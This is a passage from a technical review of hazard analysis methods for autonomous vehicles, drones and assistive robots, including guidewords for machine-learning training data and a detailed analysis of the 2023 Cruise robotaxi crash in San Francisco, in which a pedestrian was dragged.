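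The outcomes also depend on the analyst's judgement. In the table, "stop and wait" is safe but inefficient when there is a blind corner. In a similar table in York's SACE guidance, for a robot with an object in its path, the same choice is a "possible obstruction hazard". Both can be right, since a robot waiting in an empty corridor is only slow, but one waiting in front of a fire exit is dangerous. The analyst will identify the hazard only if they think of a situation like the fire exit.

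### From operating scenarios to requirements in SACE

SACE builds decision analysis into a longer process. Engineers first define what the system can do on its own, where it will operate and which operating scenarios it will meet there. They then identify its interactions with the surroundings, analyse its decisions and record the hazardous scenarios. They use these to develop the "safe operating concept", which contains the safety requirements for the whole system. The order matters because the operating scenarios determine which decisions will arise, and the hazardous scenarios determine what the requirements must prevent.

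In one hazardous scenario, a car approaches a roundabout and enters it while a cyclist is on the roundabout to the car's right. The resulting requirement must describe behaviour that someone could observe from outside the car. Requirements for the cameras or brakes come later, when there is a design.

Hawkins and colleagues leave the belief state out of the hazardous scenario because it is only a possible cause. The car endangers the cyclist whether its software missed the cyclist or misjudged the gap. The hazard stays on the list after engineers fix one cause, as with "car passes a stopped school bus".

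The decision analysis has hardly changed since Hawkins and colleagues issued the first version in July 2022. The changes in version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly concern verification.

SACE deals separately with systems that leave the conditions they were designed for. Engineers must define a "minimum risk strategy" for these cases, and the right strategy depends on the state of the system and its surroundings. A drone that loses contact with its base might normally land, but landing may be a bad choice if the wind has blown it out to sea. Engineers therefore need to analyse the choice of fallback like any other decision.

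### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. The two companies commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's utilities regulator. The firm attached a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent but did not assess the safety of the cars. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) independently combines the timelines from both documents, although Koopman had to rely on evidence that Cruise supplied and partly redacted.

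The pedestrian was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and made its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact. She survived with severe injuries.

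The car pulled over to reach a "minimal risk condition", which an SAE standard defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the risk does not have to be objectively minimal. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found three errors that led the car to continue instead of making an emergency stop. The software did not detect the woman's location, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. Exponent found no hardware or software failure.

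#### "Provided when not wanted"

Suppose an analyst applies this prompt to the function "move to a safe stop". The deviation is that the car pulls over when it should stay where it is. The analyst then looks for situations in which the car should stay, such as when a person is trapped under it, a passenger is climbing out or firefighters are working beside it. A decision table for the trapped person might look like this.

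| Person under or touching the car | In the world model | Car pulls over | Car stays where it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Drags the person | Correct |
| Yes | No | Drags the person | Safe, but based on a wrong model |
| Yes | Unknown | Drags the person | Correct |
| No | Yes | Harmless this time | Blocks the lane |
| No | No | Intended behaviour | Blocks the lane |
| No | Unknown | Harmless this time | Blocks the lane until someone checks |

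The "unknown" rows are an addition to the York method, whose examples allow only yes or no. They matter here because the software had lost track of the woman before the impact. It braked because it detected occupied space, which it treated as a possible vulnerable road user. After the collision, "unknown" would have been a more accurate entry than "no".

The prompt therefore shows that pulling over is unsafe unless the car can rule out that someone is underneath. A derived safety requirement could be: "If the car has struck something that may be a person, the car shall remain stationary until someone has confirmed that nobody is under or touching it." *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) likewise concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging.

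Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. If the car had waited, they would have connected about three seconds after it stopped. They could still have given a wrong answer, as the remote agent in Austin did. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote staff saw that evening. The team would have to specify which camera views the staff need and what the car does if nobody is sure.

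Waiting can also cause harm. The opposite prompt, "not provided when wanted", covers the case of a car that stays in its lane and blocks traffic or an ambulance. Cruise had faced strong public criticism for stranded cars, and Koopman suggests this could have influenced the design. He still considers a brief wait after a collision justified.

#### "Other than"

This guideword covers cases where the car carries out another manoeuvre instead of the right one. In San Francisco, the software classified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over when it should have stayed still. The analyst asks which kinds of collision the software distinguishes, what it does after each, and what evidence it uses to tell them apart.

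The software relied on tracking data from just before the impact, but the woman was so close that the car's body largely hid her from the lidar. SACE suggests an additional guideword for information, "erroneous but credible". Applying it to the type of collision would prompt a team to consider that the software could plausibly identify a side impact when the collision was really something worse.

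This leads to different requirements from the first prompt. The car could treat any collision as the most serious type until it has evidence otherwise. It could also look for signs that do not depend on the earlier tracking. Her legs were visible to the left side camera throughout, and a wheel began to spin 3.8 seconds after the impact because her body was resisting the car's motion. Two seconds later, the software responded to the wheel slip by slowing gradually, without recognising that someone was trapped. Unexpected resistance soon after a collision should arguably trigger an immediate stop.

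#### The problem of hindsight

These prompts seem effective partly because of hindsight. An analyst in September 2023 would have had many other states to consider and might never have written "person under the car". If they had, colleagues might have rejected the row as too unlikely. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian through this collision.

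The analyst did not have to predict the whole sequence, though. It is rare for a second car to throw a pedestrian into the lane, but many different collisions could leave a person lying under a car. A team can reduce hindsight bias by describing that state without the events that led to it. A fairer test of the guidewords would be to give the function to analysts who have never heard of the accident, and to count the false alarms as well as the useful rows. The Quinn Emanuel report excludes Cruise's safety processes, so readers cannot tell from it whether the company's engineers had considered this case.

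### Do the guidewords only restate "the wrong decision"?

Guidewords produce uninformative deviations when the function is badly chosen. For example, applying "other than" to "choose the appropriate manoeuvre" gives "the car chooses an inappropriate manoeuvre", from which the team learns nothing. Bagschik's planning keywords avoid this problem better, because an analyst can recognise a "physically not possible" path without knowing the best one.

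The York method's design partly supports the objection. It lists options and states at the decision points, and uses guidewords only in the HAZOP of the causes. In a complete decision table, "provided when not wanted" would be just a label for some of the cells.

But the prompt is useful before there is a table, especially for a function that designers regard as safe. A fallback manoeuvre usually appears in the safeguards column of a worksheet, where nobody applies guidewords to it. If the team analyses "move to a safe stop" as a function, they have to look for states in which the safeguard causes harm. STPA analysts do something similar when they look for unsafe control actions.

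Guidewords also add timing, which the York tables lack. Pulling over could have been reasonable once someone had confirmed that the road and the space under the car were clear. "Early" describes the error more precisely than "wrong decision" and leads directly to a requirement to wait. Osborne and colleagues plan to extend their method to consecutive decisions, which would help with such cases.

### Rules of the road and expert judgement

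Traffic law can sometimes supply the standard for a decision, which guidewords cannot. Before the collision, the pedestrian took 2.6 seconds to walk across the Cruise car's lane. During that time, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its learned prediction was that she would be gone when it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or take other action needed for the pedestrian's safety. An analyst could therefore record "more speed" as a deviation without knowing about the accident. Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with the law, though the words "other action" leave some room for argument.

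The crosswalk rule helps less with what happened next. Almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider collisions between other road users. Experts have to decide what a car should do when it predicts a collision in the next lane. Exponent accepted that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

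Analysts also have to choose whether to compare the car with a human driver or with a machine. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian completely by braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. A human driver could not have reacted that fast, so the braking was late only by the standard of a machine. Koopman criticises Exponent for switching between such standards, and an analyst who did the same could excuse almost any decision.

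SACE requires a definition of "sufficiently safe" but does not provide one. It cites a consultation by the UK Law Commission that offered the public three standards for automated cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. None won a majority. The pullover clearly fails the first standard, since Exponent itself wrote that an attentive driver would have stopped to investigate. The third is little help in judging a single decision, because a car could be safer than average over a year and still drag someone under its wheels. Hawkins and colleagues also note that the engineers who judge whether a risk is acceptable are usually not the people exposed to it, and want the basis for that judgement documented and communicated.

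## Guidewords for learned components and their training

When an analyst traces a missed pedestrian back through the perception software, the search often ends at a trained model. The code may be correct, but an annotator may have drawn a box in the wrong place, or nobody may have collected images at night. To find such causes, a team has to analyse how people built the model as well as how it behaves on the road.

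*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) extends HAZOP to cover both learned components and their training. The researchers tried their method, HILLS, on an autonomous underwater vehicle that finds a dock and steers itself in. YOLO, a widely used neural network for detecting objects, locates the dock in images from the vehicle's camera, and other software then plans the path.

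### Three levels of analysis

The team carries out a separate HAZOP at each of three levels.

| Level | What the team examines | Example of a deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | User, hardware, data transmission | No action | Erratic trajectory |
| Training lifecycle | Data collection, labelling, preprocessing, training settings, deployment | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy |
| Inner model | Feature extraction, object detection | Wrong extraction | Wrong outputs |

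In the first row, no data reach the classifier, so the vehicle takes no action and the current pushes it off course, which can damage it directly. A wrong label causes no direct damage because no hardware moves when someone mislabels an image. Qi and colleagues therefore call the problems at the two lower levels "latent hazards".

Three of the classic guidewords get new meanings for training. "More" and "less" refer to the amount of data, and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. There are also five new guidewords:

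- wrong: a setting or data value is incorrect;
- invalid: a value or data flow is unusable, possibly because it conflicts with another component;
- incomplete: part of a data value is missing;
- perturbed: an outside attacker has altered the data;
- incapable: nobody can label part of the data.

"Incapable" is perhaps the most useful of these guidewords. For example, some underwater images will be too murky for an annotator to tell whether they show a dock. If the developers discard these images, every remaining label may be correct, but the model never learns from the conditions in which it will have the most difficulty. The catch-all "Wrong" would not lead a team to this problem.

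### From a wrong label to an erratic trajectory

Qi and colleagues give the links between the training data and the vehicle's movement in their tables and examples, but they do not connect these links in a single chain.

1. An annotator makes a mistake, for instance by marking a dock as a rock. The deviation is "wrong label".
2. The model learns from the wrong labels, and its prediction accuracy is low. This is the latent hazard.
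3. In use, the model misclassifies what the camera sees. Qi and colleagues list misclassification among the causes of crashes and of failing to turn away from obstacles.
4. The vehicle moves into an unsafe area, which is the hazard they call "erratic trajectory".

The team can break this chain by checking the labels, requiring a minimum reliability for critical objects, adding acoustic guidance, or making the vehicle keep its distance when it is uncertain. Acoustic guidance helps regardless of what caused the misclassification, whereas checking labels removes only one cause. Qi and colleagues assume that measures at the higher levels are easier, so a team can stop before the inner-model level if it has already dealt with every hazard.

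The second link needs more detail than the worksheet gives it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training images have wrong labels. If the mistakes are scattered, they may do little harm. But if only 200 images show the dock from a steep angle and all 100 mistakes are among them, half the model's training labels for that angle are wrong. If the annotators made the same mistake in the test images, the measured accuracy won't reveal it. Scattered and concentrated mistakes would produce the same row, "wrong label", so the team should also record which images the mistakes affect.

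### Where the method works and where it does not

Guidewords work for data collection and labelling, as they do for a pipeline, because these tasks have a stated intent. For example, developers can specify that every visible dock must have a box around it, and an inspector can check the images against that instruction.

A layer inside a neural network usually has no such intent. Developers choose its size and type, but training determines which features it responds to. An analyst can therefore call its output wrong only after the whole model has given a wrong answer. Five of the six rows in the published inner-model table have the deviation "wrong extracting", and their causes are mostly development settings, such as a learning rate that is too high. These settings are worth reviewing, but a team could do that at the training level. Some layers do have an intent that an engineer can check,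 such as a final layer whose outputs must add up to one.

HILLS treats each layer as a separate part in models of up to five layers and groups the layers of larger models into blocks. Grouping keeps the worksheet short but does not provide the missing design intent.

The links between levels are also weak. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for the same guideword at two levels, so "no action" might be connected with "no localisation". This rule fails for the labelling chain. In the published tables, it would match "wrong label" with "wrong value" at the system level, where the hazard is loss of communication, but the erratic trajectory appears under "no action" and "part of action". Qi and colleagues acknowledge that experts choose guidewords subjectively and that the rule works only if they happen to choose the same ones.

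As an alternative, they propose a Bayesian network, a diagram that links events and gives the probability of each one given the events it depends on. The probabilities in their example are illustrative. They also suggest setting the probability of an attack to 100%, so the network would give the probability of the effects assuming an attack occurs.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) provides a better source for some of the numbers. It uses HAZOP and fault trees to break down a safety target for the whole vehicle into requirements for its learned component. It then estimates the probability that the component misclassifies a random input, taking into account how often each kind of input occurs in use. The case studies include a simulated underwater vehicle.

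To see why that last condition matters, suppose a model misclassifies 1% of clear images and 8% of murky ones, and 10% of the images it receives in use are murky. Its overall error rate in use is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%. If only 1% of the test images are murky, the measured rate will be about 1.07%. A team that applied the guideword "less" to the collection of murky images could find this problem before anyone relied on the lower figure.

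### Deliberate attack

The guideword "Perturbed" covers deliberate attacks, while the rest of the method deals mainly with accidents. An attacker might contaminate the training data, plant a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, or alter the inputs of a finished model so that it misclassifies them. HILLS records these attacks as "threats" alongside the latent hazards. One of its countermeasures is to check where the training data came from.

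A deliberate attack may have the same consequences as an accident. A car that fails to recognise a stop sign is equally dangerous whether mud or a deliberately placed sticker caused the error, so the team can reuse much of the worksheet. The causes and likelihood need separate treatment because an attacker can choose the most dangerous junction and try again after failing. An attacker can also disturb a sensor and its backup together, which is a problem for a method that usually considers one deviation at a time.

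### A proposal for industrial AI

*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) adapts HAZOP and three related methods to industrial AI. It is a presentation for the science division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The HSE funded the work, but the conclusions are not necessarily its policy. The example is a small driverless vehicle that carries materials around a factory, using cameras and lidar to avoid people and obstacles.

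| Parameter | Guideword | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | Misinterpretation | The vehicle takes a reflective floor for open space |
| Training data quality | Bias amplification | It detects some types of object poorly, such as dark ones |
| Model confidence | Overconfidence | It attempts a risky manoeuvre past an obstacle |
| Algorithm state | Drift | Its performance degrades over time |
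| Feature importance | Generalisation failure | It responds badly to an unfamiliar arrangement of obstacles |

These guidewords name known weaknesses of machine learning, so they help engineers who would otherwise overlook those weaknesses. But some describe a cause instead of a deviation. Bias in the data, for example, explains why the vehicle misses a dark object. "Overconfidence" works better because engineers can test for it. If a model assigns 90% confidence to a large set of detections, about 90% of them should be correct. If only 70% are, the model is overconfident, even though each output looks normal.

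#### What FMEA adds

Chambers also extends FMEA with failure modes for machine learning. Analysts rate each one from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings to get a priority number. The detection rating makes analysts consider how anyone would notice the problem, which guidewords do not. Contaminated training data gets 8 × 3 × 9 = 216. Its detection rating is the worst of the four failure modes in the table because the vehicle may perform well until it meets the situations that the contamination affects.

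Attacks are hard to rate by frequency because past frequency is a poor guide to what an attacker will do next. In the same table, an attack on the sensor input has the highest severity (10) but the lowest priority (10 × 2 × 8 = 160) because its frequency rating is only 2. Changing that rating to 4 would raise the priority to 320 and move the attack from last place to first.

Process FMEA, the version of FMEA used for manufacturing steps, also suits datasets. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), an article from an engineering software supplier, recommends it for analysing data. Analysts treat collection, labelling and splitting into training and test sets as the steps, and ask which check would catch an error in each step before the next one begins.

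#### Are the safeguards independent?

Another of the adapted methods, layer of protection analysis, estimates how often an accident gets past every safeguard. In Chambers' example, drift causes a dangerous navigation error once in ten years. The four safeguards are the vehicle's own anomaly detection, a remote operator, a separate lidar system and an emergency stop button. Their probabilities of failure are 0.1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1, which gives

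0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ collisions a year.

This is ten times better than the target of 10⁻⁵. But Chambers warns that the anomaly detector may fail together with the main model if both learned from similar data. If the detector is not counted, the result is 10⁻⁵, which just meets the target. The override and the stop button both need a person to act, so if one inattentive operator is responsible for both, they count as a single safeguard. The result then rises further to 10⁻⁴, which misses the target by a factor of ten.

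Chambers describes the case study as practical evidence for the approach, but the worksheets are conceptual and leave out hardware faults and faults that involve both hardware and AI. They show that engineers can fill in the adapted forms, but not that the new guidewords find more hazards than the old ones.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

For road vehicles, the main guidance is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It leaves vehicle-level hazard analysis to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Analysts start from the safety requirements that that analysis assigns to the AI system and ask why the system might not meet them. They focus on insufficiencies, such as a model's poor performance in fog.

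Hawkins (2025) explains in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* that engineers must analyse the AI system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable", its architectural elements. That qualification is sensible given the difficulty of applying HILLS to layers. According to Ansys, the analysis techniques can include HAZOP, fault trees, FMEA, STPA and Bayesian networks.

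Hawkins gives the example of a component that detects stop signs. The vehicle-level analysis sets how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. If it allowed one miss and the car met 200 signs over that distance, the car could miss at most 0.5% of them. Engineers then consider how many camera images the car needs to recognise a sign and how far away it must start braking. In Hawkins' example, the component must therefore detect a sign correctly in 95% of images taken within 80 m of it. It must also place the sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

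A team can apply guidewords to the dataset with these requirements in mind. "Less" could mean too few signs between 60 and 80 m away, and "part of" could mean no signs half hidden by branches. "Wrong" would cover labels that misplace the sign. If those labels are off by 1.5 m, testing against them cannot show that the component is accurate to 1.2 m.

ISO/PAS 8800 also has a section on the safety analysis of datasets. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists properties that a dataset should have, including accuracy, completeness, independence and representativeness. These can serve as HAZOP parameters. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) also offers guidewords and a set of properties for analysing data. Completeness depends on the ODD, so a dataset without night images is incomplete if the car will drive at night. Independence concerns the relation between datasets. If developers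 split consecutive video frames between the training and test sets, every image and label may be correct, but the model will be tested on images nearly identical to those it was trained on. None of the five new HILLS guidewords suggests this problem.

ISO/PAS 8800 depends on someone having already translated the vehicle's risk target into error rates for the AI. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives but a person must take over on request. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) also calls for more research on this step. The translation is manageable for a stop sign, which requires one clear response, but much harder for a pedestrian whose danger depends on what everyone else on the road does next.

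### Models without internal interfaces

In end-to-end driving, a neural network turns sensor data into a planned path or into commands for steering and braking. Vision-language-action models similarly turn images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", into robot movements. If one model does everything, it may not produce a predicted lane curvature to which an analyst could apply the guideword "less", or a list of objects from which a pedestrian could be missing.

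*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes end-to-end systems that are a single model from modular ones, whose perception, navigation and planning parts have explicit interfaces but are trained together. It applies STPA to a modular system for motorway driving, from the choice of training scenes through to operation on the road. Its 14 representative unsafe actions include omitting scenes in which cars weave between lanes at slip roads, and training the model to favour efficient cruising over safe merging.

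The second example is a useful addition to HILLS because it concerns what the developers reward. The guideword "other than" applies well to the intent of a training objective, because the model may learn to pursue something other than what its developers want. Kou and colleagues claim that traditional methods would overlook many of their hazards, but they did not have a second team analyse the same system. Their way of opening the "black box" depends on the interfaces between modules, so it does not help with a single model.

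*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simulated delivery drone controlled by a single model, which learned by trial and error to turn observations directly into actions. It divides the flight, rather than the model, into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, then applies prompts to each phase. During obstacle avoidance, the drone might fail to avoid a tree, swerve when there is no tree, react too late, or react too weakly. An observer can recognise all of these failures without knowing how the model works.

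The team then looked for conditions that caused such behaviour. The drone got past a single tree on every run in still air and in wind of 2.25 m/s. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed the failures mainly to the drone reacting too strongly or too weakly. They proposed training it in gradually stronger wind and penalising it for flying too close to obstacles, but have not published results from the retrained drone.

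They concluded that the original drone was safe to use in winds up to 4.5 m/s if its obstacles resembled those in training. Their results do not justify this. Even in still air, the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25 m minimum, which they had listed as a hazard in their own analysis. They also did few runs, and a drone that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without failing.

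Dividing a mission into phases can leave out phases, just as a function list can leave out functions. Senczyszyn and colleagues took the phases from successful flights, so a phase that occurs only when something goes wrong, such as recovering after clipping a branch, may be missing. They acknowledge that the division relies heavily on expert judgement and that the tests may miss rare cases.

#### Instructions in words

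A robot that follows spoken or written instructions can cause harm by doing exactly what someone asked. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of mixing incompatible cleaning agents. The robot could make every movement accurately, so an analyst applying guidewords to grip or speed would find no deviation.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a check on the instruction itself. A language model examines the task, the surroundings and the user for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards, which makes 12 cells. "Consequential" covers actions that seem safe but have a dangerous result, such as mixing the cleaning agents. The check works without access to the robot's internal reasoning, but the language model filling in the cells can make mistakes. If the same model also plans the robot's actions, it may miss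 the danger both times. Another limitation is that the check applies to systems that produce a plan and code before the robot moves, which a model that goes directly from images to movements doesn't do.

Some newer driving models produce written reasoning as well as a path, according to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*. Analysts could apply guidewords to that text, for instance by asking what happens if it leaves out a cyclist. But a plausible explanation may not accurately describe how the model chose the path, so correct reasoning in the text would be weak evidence that the choice was safe.

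Analysing what the vehicle does is more dependable. *What's Really Different with AI?* argues for separating problems caused by AI from those caused by open roads, where a child may step out from behind a van whatever software the car uses. The six deviations that Graubohm and colleagues derived from visible behaviour still apply to an end-to-end car. The analyst can record "car does not slow down enough for the bend", but not "predicted curvature too low". The resulting requirements have to apply to the training data, the ODD or a separate monitor, because the car has no perception component to apply them to.

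### When to reopen the study

The effects of retraining a model are harder to contain than those of replacing a pump, because retraining can change the model's response to any input, including inputs unrelated to the reason for retraining. An average score may hide these changes. Suppose the old version misses pedestrians in 50 of 1,000 recorded encounters and the new version misses them in 30. If only 10 of those 30 are among the original 50, the new version fails in 20 encounters where the old one succeeded. The team should compare the versions case by case and look for a pattern in the new failures.

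How much of the study to repeat depends on the change.

| Change | What the team should reopen |
|---|---|
| Retraining on more data of the same kind | Dataset worksheet, and causes and test results for every output deviation |
| New training objective | The same, plus decisions and vehicle behaviour |
| New sensor or new type of output | Perception worksheet and shared causes of failure |
| Larger ODD, such as driving at night | Vehicle-level hazards, scenes and dataset completeness |
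| No update, but different surroundings | Assumptions about the ODD and other road users, and dataset representativeness |

The vehicle-level hazards will often stay the same after retraining, but the reasons for dismissing some of them may no longer hold, as with Waymo's school-bus defect.

The standards now cover the period after release. ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment, and ISO (2022) added a clause on operation when it revised ISO 21448. The team should also reopen the study after an incident. Qi and colleagues suggest using recordings of the event to look for causes the team missed.

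The last row of the table is the hardest to act on because no software release prompts anyone to check. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes monitors that compare incoming data with the training data, track changes in the model's confidence, or flag unfamiliar inputs. They do not need the correct answer, so they can run while the car is driving. However, monitoring confidence can fail if the model is overconfident, because its confidence may stay high when its answers get worse. Chambers warns that scheduled and event-triggered reviews can both miss some risks that change over time, and calls for continuous monitoring.

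## Guidewords for people working with robots

A robot that touches people or hands them things depends on what those people do. A patient may let go of a walking aid, or a worker may reach for a part before the robot has stopped moving. No component has failed in either case, and the person may have behaved reasonably. To find such deviations, analysts need a task description that includes the person's actions alongside the robot's.

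In Guiochet's method, HAZOP-UML, the analyst applies guidewords to the elements of Unified Modeling Language (UML) diagrams, the standard diagrams software engineers use to describe systems. These elements replace the parameters that a HAZOP team would otherwise choose.

His main example is MIRAS, a robotic walking frame for elderly people who need more help than an ordinary wheeled frame can give. It has a mobile base and a moving handlebar. It helps the patient stand up, walk and sit down, monitors their heartbeat and fatigue, and can call the medical staff.

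HAZOP-UML uses three of UML's thirteen diagrams:

- a use case diagram shows what people use the robot for, such as "help the patient stand up";
- a sequence diagram shows what the person and the robot do to each other, in order;
- a state machine shows the robot's operating modes and what makes it change from one to another.

### "The robot is in front of the patient"

Each use case has conditions that must hold before it starts, when it ends or throughout. "Help the patient stand up" has nine.

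- Before: the patient is sitting, the robot is waiting to help, the robot is in front of the patient, and the battery has enough charge to help the patient up and later down again.
- At the end: the patient is standing, and the robot is in a mode in which it moves in response to the patient's pushes.
- Throughout: the patient holds both handles, the robot is in standing-up mode, and the patient's physiological readings are acceptable.

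Six guidewords apply to each condition. The meanings below are Guiochet's, and the first example is too. The others are illustrations.

| Guideword | Meaning for a condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No / none | Nothing checks the condition, so it may be true or false | The patient tries to stand when the robot is not in position |
| Other than | The robot takes a false condition for true, or the reverse | The robot registers two hands on the handles when there is only one |
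| As well as | The condition holds, but something unexpected is also true | The patient is sitting, but with one foot under the robot |
| Part of | The robot checks only some of the condition | The battery can lift the patient but not lower them again |
| Early | The check comes too soon | The robot reads the heart rate before the effort of standing raises it |
| Late | The check comes too late | The robot notices a released handle when the patient is already falling |

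Nine conditions and six guidewords give 54 possible deviations. In the first row, the patient has to make an excessive effort without proper support and may fall, which Guiochet classes as catastrophic for this robot.

The worksheet has one column for the effect on the use case and another for the effect in the real world. Here, the first might be "the patient cannot stand up" and the second "the patient falls". Analysts also list their assumptions, which doctors and robot engineers later confirm or correct.

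### A message from the patient

In a sequence diagram, each action between the person and the robot is a "message". It can be a spoken command, a button press or, as in this example, physical contact. The patient grips the handles and the robot detects the grip. The patient then pulls, and the robot enters standing-up mode, supports the patient on the way up and changes to walking mode when they are upright.

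A message has five attributes, each with its own guidewords. The last column again gives illustrative examples, using the message "the patient pulls on the handles".

| Attribute | Guidewords | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order | No, other than, as well as, more than, less than, before, after, part of, reverse | Before: the patient pulls before the robot has detected their grip |
| Timing | As well as, early, later | Later: the patient rests for a minute before pulling |
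| Sender and receiver | No, other than, as well as, reverse, more, less | Reverse: the robot pulls the patient up before they are ready |
| Condition for sending | No / none, other than, as well as, part of, late | None here, but the later change to walking mode must wait until the patient is upright |
| Content | No / none, more, less, as well as, part of, other than | More: the patient pulls too hard |

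The analyst could take the last row further. The patient might pull hard because their legs are weak or they are afraid of falling. If the wheels are free, the robot may roll towards the patient, who then loses support and falls back. A derived safety requirement could be to lock the wheels until the patient is upright.

### A change to alarm mode

The state machine has a transition from every assistance mode to alarm mode. Its triggering event is a physiological problem, and its action is to alert the medical staff. Some transitions also have a condition. For example, the robot starts helping the patient stand only if they are holding both handles.

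Guiochet gives guidewords for each part of a transition:

- Destination: "other than" means that the robot enters the wrong mode.
- Transition: "no" means that the robot does not change mode when it should, and "never" that the event or condition can't occur.
- Event: "no" means that the robot changes mode although nothing has happened. "Other than" means that it ignores the right event or responds to a wrong one.
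- Condition: the six guidewords for use case conditions apply again.
- Action: "no", "other than", "as well as", "part of", "early", "late", "more" and "less" describe an action that is missing, wrong, incomplete, badly timed or of the wrong size.

For the alarm, applying "no" to the event gives a false alarm. "Other than" covers a patient who faints while the robot stays in walking mode. Applying "late" to the action gives a case where the robot changes mode at once but the staff hear about it too late. The MIRAS hazard list includes both late or missing alarms and frequent false alarms, which staff may learn to ignore. A more sensitive alarm would reduce late and missing alarms but increase false ones. One of the study's recommendations avoids this conflict for lost connections. The robot regularly sends a signal to the staff's control panel, and an alarm goes off if the signal stops.

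### Results in three projects

Guiochet reports results for MIRAS and for two European projects on factory robots, PHRIENDS and SAPHARI, which both concerned a robot arm on a mobile base that works in areas open to people. The figures below combine the analyses of conditions and messages.

| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 39 | 45 | 54 |
| Messages | 91 | 52 | 122 |
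| Deviations examined | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Deviations the analyst found meaningful | 768 (45%) | 297 (30%) | 152 (6%) |
| Meaningful deviations with a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

Each study took less than half a person-month. In ten working days, the SAPHARI analyst would have had less than two minutes per deviation on average. A single analyst did most of the work because doctors and engineers had already contributed their knowledge to the diagrams. Another member of the laboratory then revised the analysis, and the experts discussed and approved the resulting lists.

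The analysts varied greatly in the share of deviations they found meaningful. PHRIENDS and SAPHARI had similar robots, but the PHRIENDS analyst found five times as many deviations meaningful and identified fewer hazards. The SAPHARI analyst may have skipped deviations that repeated an earlier result, or the two analysts may have had different standards for what to record. It is impossible to tell from these projects, because no two analysts studied the same robot independently.

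The MIRAS analysis contained a lot of repetition. The analyst recorded "the patient falls because the robot unbalances them" 98 times (51 from conditions, 37 from messages and 10 from state transitions). Guiochet does not see this as a problem, since the aim is to find the hazard, whichever guideword leads to it. But it makes the number of deviations a poor measure of what a study has achieved.

Some guidewords were also more useful than others. In PHRIENDS, "other than" accounted for 95 of the 179 meaningful deviations of conditions, while "late" accounted for three. When analysing the order of messages, the analyst never used "less than" or "part of", because the diagrams neither specified how often a message should be sent nor broke messages into parts. Guiochet kept these guidewords for robots that need them.

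#### Comparison with an earlier hazard analysis

A safety analyst and robotics experts had also applied preliminary hazard analysis, a workshop method for listing hazards early in a project, to MIRAS. They found 8 of the 16 hazards. HAZOP-UML found those eight and eight more, including falls with a late or missing alarm, sudden movements while the robot carries the patient on its seat, and a robot that keeps moving after it should have switched to a safe mode. Another was that the robot might get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. The analyst found this hazard only once, in the analysis of use cases, but it could delay treatment.

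This is encouraging, though Guiochet does not report whether the HAZOP-UML analyst had seen the earlier list. If they had, finding the same eight hazards again would not be surprising. The comparison also cannot reveal hazards that both analyses missed.

Use cases and messages complemented each other. For example, 70 of the 72 entries for a patient who loses their balance without falling came from messages. Guiochet analyzed a state machine only for MIRAS, and this mostly found hazards already identified from the other diagrams. Its 19 transitions produced 215 deviations, 161 of which led to recommendations. He still considers the analysis worthwhile because it suggests different causes and remedies.

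### What the diagrams leave out

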